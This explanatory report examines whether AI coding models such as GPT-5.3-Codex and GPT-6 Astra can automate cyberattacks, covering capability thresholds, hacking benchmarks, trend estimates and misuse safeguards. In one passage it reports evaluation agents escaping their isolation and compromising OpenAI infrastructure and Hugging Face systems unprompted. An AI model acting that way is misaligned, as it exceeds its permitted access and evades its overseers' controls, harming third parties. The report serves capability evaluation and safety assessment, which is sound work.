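# Whether tests can detect that AI coding models can automate cyberattacks, and how safeguards against misuse are tested

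## What does it mean for an AI model to automate a cyberattack?

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a language model for programming. The model works as an agent. A user gives it a task, and it writes code, runs it and uses the results to decide what to do next, sometimes for hours. Much of a hacker's work follows a similar process. OpenAI did not know whether the model could carry out a cyberattack on its own, but released it with the most extensive protections against misuse for hacking that the company had used up to then.

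OpenAI described that uncertainty in two ways on the same day, and the second statement was broader than the first. In the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence it can automate cyber attacks end-to-end". In the safety report released with the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold". High is a level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model can reach it without running a whole attack, because automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws is enough, even if people do the rest.

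The launch-post sentence is also hard to take literally, because OpenAI reported in the system card that the model had a "breadth of end-to-end successes" on simulated networks. The missing evidence must therefore concern attacks on tougher targets than those simulations, which OpenAI acknowledged in the same document did not yet represent a hardened target.

The sources also differ slightly on how sure OpenAI was. The launch post uses the word "classify" for the model's High rating, while the system card uses "treating". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quotes chief executive Sam Altman writing that the model "hits 'high'", which is firmer than either. The system card's wording is the one to rely on because the card explains the decision. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all of OpenAI's canary thresholds, which are test scores above which the company no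 longer claims that a dangerous capability is absent. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached High, so it acted as if it had.

### The stages of an intrusion

In an invented example, an attacker wants to know how much Harrow Freight, a haulage company, will bid for a large contract.

1. Finding a target. The attacker settles on Harrow because a rival will pay for the figure, and looks at which of its systems face the internet.
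2. First access. Harrow's booking website has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw in its software. The attacker has an exploit, a working way to use the flaw, and gets a foothold on the machine that runs the site.
3. Gaining privileges. The foothold carries only the rights of a minor program. The attacker finds a way to act as an administrator.
4. Moving between machines. The bid isn't on the web server, so the attacker works across the office network towards the computer that holds it.
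5. Reaching the goal. The attacker copies the bid and leaves, ideally before anyone at Harrow notices.

Real intrusions are messier than this outline, and an intruder may have to gain privileges again on each new machine. But the outline matches the scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks. In one, the model explores an online retailer's network, gains greater privileges, moves between machines and collects data.

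The stages of an attack have to connect, so skill at one stage is weak evidence of the ability to carry out the whole attack. If an agent gets one try at each of Harrow's five stages and has an independent 80% chance of succeeding at each, it will complete the attack about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An agent that notices a failure and tries another way will do much better, and one that trips an alarm early may do worse. OpenAI reviewed past incidents of severe harm and found that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, driving an attack from end to end towards a goal, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden.

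### Who does the rest?

The Harrow story leaves out a lot of work, such as choosing the company, renting the computers from which the attack ran, and selling the price to the rival. When people say that an AI system "fully automated" an attack, they may mean that it did all of this, or only that nobody typed commands between the second stage and the fifth.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how much those readings differ. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two later OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security settings. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI gave the agents only an objective, and they worked out the steps themselves. However, AISI had picked the target and supplied the attacking computer, and a configuration mistake let the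 models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The models obtained the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which a criminal would still have had to turn into money.

An AI model can also choose the target. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how agents in the company's hacking evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The incident went further than Zero Energy in automating the choice of target, but OpenAI had supplied the computers and started the evaluation.

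It is harder to judge whether a person who only approves steps is directing the work. On a user's own machine, GPT-5.3-Codex runs by default in an isolated environment, and the user can approve commands that need to go beyond it. A user who reads each request and sometimes refuses is directing the work, unlike one who approves every request without reading it. The session logs would look much the same in both cases.

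A rough ladder, with Harrow as the example, might look like this:

| Level | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explains a flaw or drafts a piece of code | Everything else, including running the code |
| Single task | Completes one stage, such as getting into the booking site | Choose the stages and join them up |
| Supervised attack | Works through several stages and proposes the next move | Approve or correct the moves, and help when the system gets stuck |
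| End-to-end automation | Carries the attack from a stated goal to its effect | State the goal; supply tools and perhaps a starting point |
| Self-directed campaign | Also picks targets, obtains servers and uses the proceeds | Little or nothing once it is running |

The term "full automation" is best kept for end-to-end automation, in which an AI system carries an attack from a stated goal to its effect and no human guides the steps. Zero Energy fits that description inside a simulation. The ladder ranks attacks by how independently the AI system acts, not by how much harm they do. A skilled crew supervising an AI system in an attack on a hospital could do far more damage than a fully automated attack on an abandoned web server.

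### The wording of High and Critical

OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Ordinary fraud and most ransomware fall well below that. A model rated High significantly increases the risk of such harm by existing means, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model rated Critical introduces a new way to cause such harm, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

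For cybersecurity, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework names two ways of doing so:

- "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets"
- or else "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities"

Critical also has two alternatives, and either is sufficient:

- The model, equipped with tools, can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". It has to manage this in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and "without human intervention". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know of.)
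- The model is able to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", where its instructions amount to "only a high level desired goal".

"Reasonably hardened" has no defined scale. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its simulated networks fell short of a hardened target because they lacked "defenses and monitoring" that could disrupt an attack in progress. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened, and the network did have automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security notes that no security team was watching and that AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections for technical reasons. It is clearer to call a target hardened if it has strong security settings and up-to-date software, and defended if people or software actively watch it and respond when an attack begins. The Critical definition omits "reasonably", presumably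 to set a higher standard, but does not specify how much higher.

OpenAI's Critical threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many". In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model named Astra met the threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did. The expert assessments described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concerned a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Both are demanding targets, and success against them probably carries over to plenty of weaker software, but extending the result from two products to "many" critical systems is an inference.

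The framework gives slightly more guidance on what counts as "novel", mentioning new zero-days and new methods of command and control, the channel through which an intruder directs captured machines. It doesn't address a common case, an attack that combines familiar techniques in an order nobody has tried. Whether such an attack counts as novel could depend on how strict the judge is.

The Critical threshold also requires the model to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's plain-language explanation of the threshold describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. That condition is weaker, since a model could meet it even if a person guided a few of the steps. The difference matters in practice. When Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent sometimes stopped early, often because it asked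 for hints or gave up, and Irregular resumed the session so that it would continue. Telling an agent to continue gives it no hacking knowledge, and a simple script could do it, so counting it as human help seems too strict. A hint about where to look would be different, but the framework's definition doesn't separate the two cases. The framework does list "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry through a long attack without human direction, including by deceiving people where needed, but only as a subject for further research with no threshold of its own.

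*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the emphasis on automation is a mistake. It calls the High threshold "pretty vague" and points out that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates anything. This worry is sound. The framework may cover such a boost, because its condition is the removal of bottlenecks and the word "including" introduces the two kinds of automation as examples. But both examples begin with "automating", and OpenAI chose the hacking tests for GPT-5.3-Codex to match skills that it associates with those two routes. The tests could therefore miss a model that made a criminal crew five times faster but never finished an attack alone. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so this wording may change.

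### What the model can do and what a user can get

High and Critical describe what a model can do without restrictions. To measure this, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a lower bound because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. AISI did something similar with Zero Energy. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

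Customers use the model with safeguards against misuse. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave logged-in users the advanced hacking capabilities by default, but monitored their use and required people who used them heavily to verify their identity. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse plainly harmful requests, such as stealing credentials. Automated monitors could send risky requests to an older, less capable model, though OpenAI predicts in *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, that this would affect only a very small portion of traffic. Goldman reports that OpenAI withheld full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

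AI companies need to vet users because they often can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a developer who wants to fix a program or a thief who wants to rob its owner. The model needs the same skill to answer either of them. By November 2026, OpenAI was going further and offering one model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to selected customers it had vetted, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Whether a model can automate an attack may therefore depend on whether the user is an OpenAI tester, a vetted security firm or an anonymous subscriber.

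Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that an attacker who got past the models' safeguards would still have to gain a first foothold in a real network, then avoid or outpace the people defending it. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that a person steering the agent might improve its results. A model's score when working alone can therefore overstate what an ordinary subscriber could do with it and understate what an expert could do.

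A developer can take back access to a model but not the model's capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates hacking misuse as relatively low-stakes for this reason, at least when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can withdraw it once misuse becomes clear. This safeguard depends on someone noticing small attacks before a large one. It doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. In February 2026, OpenAI predicted that many models, including open-weight ones, would soon be capable of serious hacking.

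## Do gains in coding carry over to hacking?

OpenAI sells GPT-5.3-Codex as a programming tool, and most of the scores in its launch post measure programming or general computer work. Developers publish coding scores with most major models, so if hacking ability rises in step with coding ability, outsiders can use those scores as an easy early warning that a model has become dangerous. The two abilities have grown at about the same speed since late 2024, but a coding score can stay the same from one model to the next while hacking results rise sharply.

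### What the two jobs share

Programmers who join an old project spend a lot of time reading other people's code, and so do people hunting for vulnerabilities, though they are looking for different things. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a weakness from building an exploit for it. Finding a weakness is close to code review. Building an exploit is more like debugging in reverse, because the exploit writer starts from a flaw and looks for an input that makes the program misbehave in one exact way, whereas a programmer starts from a crash and looks for the cause. Both work in a terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer, and both may spend hours on attempts that mostly fail.

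A feature that helps a model with long coding jobs can also help an attacker. Long jobs are hard for a language model because it can process only a limited amount of text at once. GPT-5.3-Codex uses compaction, which condenses its earlier work so that it can carry on. OpenAI credits compaction, among other improvements, for the model's ability to build complex games over several days, working through millions of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). In the system card, OpenAI also credits compaction for steady progress on long hacking challenges.

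*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the American research institute RAND, gives more evidence that coding and hacking skills overlap. RAND used capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to recover a hidden string. Novices and fairly technical users had found the harder challenges very difficult, even with help from 2025 chatbots. RAND now considers complex tasks of this kind to be within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. The models had also improved in the meantime, so not all of the change can be attributed to the coding agent.

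Coding tests leave out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. In SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, the model gets a real software project and a description of a feature to add, and hidden tests check whether the feature works and the rest of the software still does. No one is defending the project, so a programmer whose code fails ten times loses only a few minutes. An intruder at Harrow Freight who fails to log in ten times may alert an administrator. The intruder also has no description of the finished job. The bid could be on a computer the intruder hasn't found yet, or in a file with an unhelpful name, and no test will confirm that the copy the intruder finds is the final version.

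### GPT-5.3-Codex against its predecessor

The coding and computer-use scores below come from OpenAI's launch post. The hacking scores come from the system card, where OpenAI also reports results from Irregular, the outside security company.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Add features to real software | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |
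| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks in a terminal | 64.0% | 77.3% | +13.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Do office tasks on a visual desktop | 38.2% | 64.7% | +26.5 |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% | +3 |
| Irregular, vulnerability research | Find flaws and build exploits | 75% | 72% | −3 |
| Irregular, evasion | Get past detection and defences | 52% | 53% | +1 |
| Irregular, network attack | Carry out common attack sequences | 68% | 86% | +18 |
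| OpenAI's Cyber Range | Complete multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% | +27 |

The scores for exploiting individual flaws hardly changed, and neither did the SWE-Bench Pro score. The large hacking gains came on tests that combine several steps. There were also large gains in using a terminal and a desktop, where a model also has to act, look at the result and adjust.

Small improvements in reliability could produce this pattern. OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds. In a hypothetical twenty-step attack, an agent with an independent 80% chance of completing each step has about a 17% chance of completing the whole attack at least once in sixteen attempts. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, the chance of completing the attack rises to about 87%. The same improvement would therefore raise the score by 10 percentage points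 on a test of one step and by about 70 on a test of the whole attack.

OpenAI's launch post reports CTF scores of 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the system card reports no material change in peak performance. The system card counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds, while the launch post gives no scoring rule. If the launch post shows averages over single attempts, the two documents could both be right, and GPT-5.3-Codex more reliably solves challenges that GPT-5.2-Codex could already solve sometimes. If this guess is correct, single-task hacking improved more than the table suggests.

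A larger jump had come a few months earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that CTF scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, then a standard coding benchmark, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have seen slow progress over a period that included the jump in CTF scores.

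Specialisation might explain part of the CTF jump, since GPT-5 is a general model and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a specialised coding agent. But it made almost no difference in the next generation. In the launch post, the general GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% on CTFs and its coding version scored 67.4%, and the two were within two points of each other on every coding test. These results are at least consistent with a common source for coding and hacking ability.

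OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex directly to find software vulnerabilities, which it hadn't done with earlier models, so the hacking gains might have little to do with better programming. However, such training should mostly help a model find flaws, and the new model did slightly worse on Irregular's vulnerability challenges, even though there was plenty of room to improve. The gains look more like a general improvement in long, self-directed work. This evidence comes from only one pair of models, and the rise from 53% to 80% amounts to just four of the Cyber Range's fifteen scenarios. The older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 60%. Irregular's comparison is also imperfect because it used different supporting software for at least one of the earlier models.

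Irregular's hardest test, CyScenarioBench, showed no gain. It requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes GPT-5.2-Codex as strong on separate skills but unable to complete any of the test's scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed none either. An open-weight model that AISI tested in July 2026 had a similar weakness. It matched a February 2026 frontier model on narrow hacking tasks but only a November 2025 model on simulated networks.

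A sharp rise in a coding score, especially on long terminal tasks, is therefore a good reason to run hacking tests, but they are still worth running if the score is flat.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

Percentages from different tests have no common unit. METR, a research non-profit, uses one that applies to both coding and hacking: the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, describes how he borrowed the method for hacking. Researchers collect tasks that range from very short to very long, and time experts on them or ask experts for estimates. They then run a model on every task and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to its successes against the logarithm of the human time:

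P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon at 50% success. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/b halvings, because the natural logarithm of the odds at 80% (four to one) is about 1.39. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a steepness of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 36 minutes, so a horizon means little without its success rate. The horizon also measures how long tasks take a human, not how long the model works on them.

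To estimate a trend, researchers fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models by release date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months, so a revision that looks modest can double the yearly growth factor.

AISI made almost exactly that revision in February 2026. It had estimated in November 2025 that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the tests used separate tasks such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), required 80% success, and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of 16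 minutes. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected partners, then did better than the trend predicted. Six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. When a model almost never fails, the fitted curve has no clear point at which to turn down, so AISI could tell that the horizons were long but not how long. It left open whether the two models were isolated exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

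In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated the size of the break with a different method, combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests of exploit development on real software and from AISI's simulated networks. Scores on several other benchmarks were already close to the maximum, which could hide the gap between the two models.

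Lyptus Research produced the largest published hacking study of this type among those that report both the number of experts and the total number of tasks. Peters founded the Australian non-profit, according to his Manifund grant page, *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. The study covered 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that models complete with 50% success grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) gives the study's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

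| Estimate | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | Hacking | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's results since late 2024, as AISI calculates them | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

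The recent figures for hacking and software are close, which is the best evidence that the two abilities rise together. But this doesn't show that training a model to code makes it a better hacker, because better general reasoning or planning could raise both. The figures may also be close partly because the tests overlap. Epoch AI lists NL2Bash among the benchmarks that Lyptus ran, and the NL2Bash tasks involve turning plain-language instructions into terminal commands, which is a form of programming.

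### Where the estimates are weak

A model's horizon depends heavily on how many tokens the tester lets it use. When Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress from a higher limit alone. On AISI's simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator. Newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit probably makes the trend look slower than it is. AISI kept its low limit anyway because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

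The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), Peters's first study, has a related problem because it relied heavily on solving times from hacking competitions. It found a horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025, far below METR's results for software, and Peters later agreed that the competition times could explain much of the difference. When competitors finish a task quickly, a model that solves it is credited with a shorter task. The study's doubling time of about 5 months is less vulnerable to this error, since cutting all the human times by the same proportion would leave the growth rate unchanged.

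The coding scores also have faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI also examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead.

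OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of them as broken, while experienced engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, which makes a model look worse than it is. Others checked so little that an unfinished solution could pass.

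The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solves every sound task. Progress was also uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives scores of 55.6% for GPT-5.2, 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 57.7% for GPT-5.4. Scores barely rose across these releases, although GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. It solved about three more tasks than GPT-5.2-Codex, on a benchmark with about 220 faulty tasks.

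## What do tests of single hacking skills measure?

Capture-the-flag tasks are easier to mark than the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The designer hides a string, called the flag, where only someone who exploits the system's weakness should be able to read it. Nobody can guess the flag, so a solver who submits it has almost certainly broken in, and a program can mark the task by comparing the submitted string with the flag.

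OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on public hacking challenges of five kinds: web applications, reverse engineering, exploiting running programs, cryptography, and miscellaneous. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, college, and professional levels by the knowledge they require. As models improved, OpenAI stopped reporting results for the first two levels. A professional challenge takes at least two linked exploitation steps, and pasting in a textbook example won't solve it. The model works on a Linux machine with common hacking tools installed. Software called a harness passes the model's commands to the machine and returns the results.

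OpenAI acknowledges that these challenges follow an attack path the designer scripted and test technical skills in isolation. The challenges leave out planning a campaign, deceiving people and adapting to an opponent. Solvers also know that a way in exists, so they have good reason to keep looking after every obvious idea fails. Someone attacking Harrow Freight's booking website doesn't know whether one exists, and could spend a week on software with no usable flaw.

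CTFs have also become much less useful for distinguishing strong models. Scores on Cybench, a widely used public set of CTFs, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

### Known flaws in real web applications

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on software that people actually run. It uses 40 critical flaws in free web applications, taken from the US government's public vulnerability database and all published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. The researchers rebuilt each application in isolation and reproduced an attack on it, which typically took 5 to 24 hours per flaw. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as reading a secret table in the database, logging in as the administrator or knocking the site offline. A grading program next to the application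 checks for these outcomes automatically.

In the benchmark's "one-day" setting, the agent receives the published description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" setting, it receives only basic information about the application and the list of goals. The name is misleading because these flaws are public and a model may have read about them in training.

The best agents of early 2025 exploited up to 13% of the flaws when given descriptions of them and five attempts at each. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87% under harder conditions. OpenAI scored single attempts and withheld both the descriptions and the source code, so the models had to probe each application from outside. It ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had technical trouble moving the benchmark to its own systems, but GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% even if it had failed the other six.

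OpenAI ran each task three times, for 102 attempts per model, so the gap of three percentage points between the two models amounts to only about three attempts. OpenAI still describes the result as slightly more consistent and as a potential indicator of High capability.

OpenAI also used version 1.0 of the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that improve themselves, notes that a later audit found problems with the validity of the original design. Version 2.0 included corrections, and version 2.1.0 changed one of the success criteria, so the 90% score can't be compared with scores on the newer versions. OpenAI lists a different limitation, that flaws in web applications matter less widely than flaws in operating systems, and its experts consider the flaws in CVE-Bench relatively straightforward.

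### How many attempts to count

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers often run several attempts and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c out of n attempts succeed, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures. Suppose a model solves a CTF once in 16 attempts, the number OpenAI ran. There are 1,820 ways to pick 12 of the 16, and 455 of them contain only failures, so pass@12 is 75%, while pass@1 is about 6%.

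Two successes in 16 attempts raise pass@12 to 95%. Five raise it to 100%, because any group of 12 attempts must then include at least one success. Under this formula, a model that solves a challenge five times in 16 gets the same score as one that solves it every time.

OpenAI may have calculated pass@12 differently, because it writes that it recorded the measure "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. If that means the best twelve of the sixteen attempts, a challenge solved only once scores 100% instead of 75%, and the measure is equivalent to pass@16. The difference is largest for challenges that a model rarely solves.

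OpenAI used pass@12 on CTFs to measure peak skill, which matters because an attacker with a copy of Harrow's booking software can fail eleven times in private and use the twelfth attempt on the real site. On CVE-Bench, it used pass@1 to measure consistency, which matters because repeated attempts cost money and, against a live website, may also alert systems that watch for large numbers of attempts.

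Comparing a model's first-attempt score with its score over several attempts can show why it fails. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page that relays OpenAI's figures, gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four independent attempts. Its actual score was much lower, so most of its failures must have been on tasks it could rarely or never do. Astra solved most of the tasks it first failed when given up to three more attempts.

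### Flaws that a model may have read about

Contamination, which undermined SWE-bench Verified, is hard to avoid in hacking tests because security researchers publish their work. A model that exploits a flaw from 2024 may have worked out the exploit or drawn on an article about it in its training data.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is designed to limit this problem. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all reported in 2024 or later. The model receives the source code, a short description and the patch, which is the developers' fix and shows where the flaw was. It must then build an exploit against a standard version of V8 with its usual protections switched on.

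Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A program checks each step, so the scores show where a model gets stuck. In the main test, every model used the same plain harness and had 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They counted the best result from three runs. They also tested models with coaching during the run, and tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own coding tool.

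| Model and harness | Flaws triggered, out of 41 | Some control inside the engine | Attacker's code running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain harness | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, with coaching | 32 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding tool | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, plain harness | 37 | 35 | 18 |

GPT-5.5 would have scored fairly close to Mythos Preview on a test that stopped at triggering the flaw, because the gap becomes wide only in the later steps. Epoch AI credits two new benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, with showing this difference.

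Lee and Brumley acknowledge that public write-ups of the flaws exist. Their checks use random values and change the memory layout between rounds, so a model can't succeed by copying an address from an article. None of the 429 submissions they found with fixed addresses earned credit for the relevant steps. They observed the agents recalling general techniques, much as a human researcher would, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. A model could still remember how a particular exploit works and write it again.

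Four months later, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for the model, reported a score of 100% on the benchmark. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second set of 20 newer high-severity V8 flaws, labelled June–August 2026. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set, compared with 100% on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, compared with 78.5%.

Memorisation could explain the fall, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, or V8's protections may have improved. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would need equally difficult flaws from before and after the models' training. The newer set does show the gap between the two models better, because Astra had reached the maximum score on the original set. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original set and about 3.4 times Sol's on the newer one.

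Astra also found two zero-days during this test and used them in an exploit. V8's maintainers didn't know about these flaws, so Astra is very unlikely to have read about them. Finding them is better evidence that Astra can discover flaws than its 39% score, because the test supplies known flaws and mainly measures how well a model can exploit them.

Irregular avoids contamination by keeping its tasks secret. Each of its Atomic Tasks tests one basic skill, such as taking apart a network protocol or analysing an unusual form of encryption. The leading models' average score on the hard tasks was near zero until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and supporting software.

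Models can reach the maximum score even on tests that are kept secret. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with Sol's 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with Sol's 85%. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so the two it never solved must both be in the remaining category, evasion.

### Real systems with no planted flaw

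Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark with more room to measure stronger models. The benchmark gives the model access to a real product, such as a phone, a router or a database, and sets a goal such as reading a protected file. The product keeps many of its normal defences. A hidden flag or similar marker still proves success, but nobody has planted a flaw or prepared a route to the flag. If the product is up to date, the designers may not know of any route.

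Some challenges use older software with known flaws, so solving a challenge doesn't always mean discovering a new flaw. Irregular records which challenges these are, but doesn't report Astra's results on them separately.

Because the designers don't know the solution, they have to predict how hard each challenge is. They consider, for example, how closely security researchers have already examined the software and how many flaws an attack would probably need to combine. A challenge's difficulty can change when a vendor fixes a flaw or somebody publishes one, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot of the benchmark and at the same time.

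On one such snapshot, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular breaks the results down by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions don't look very accurate. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that the prediction for any single challenge can be wrong, but here whole groups are out of order. The overall rise from 34 to 86 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on these predictions.

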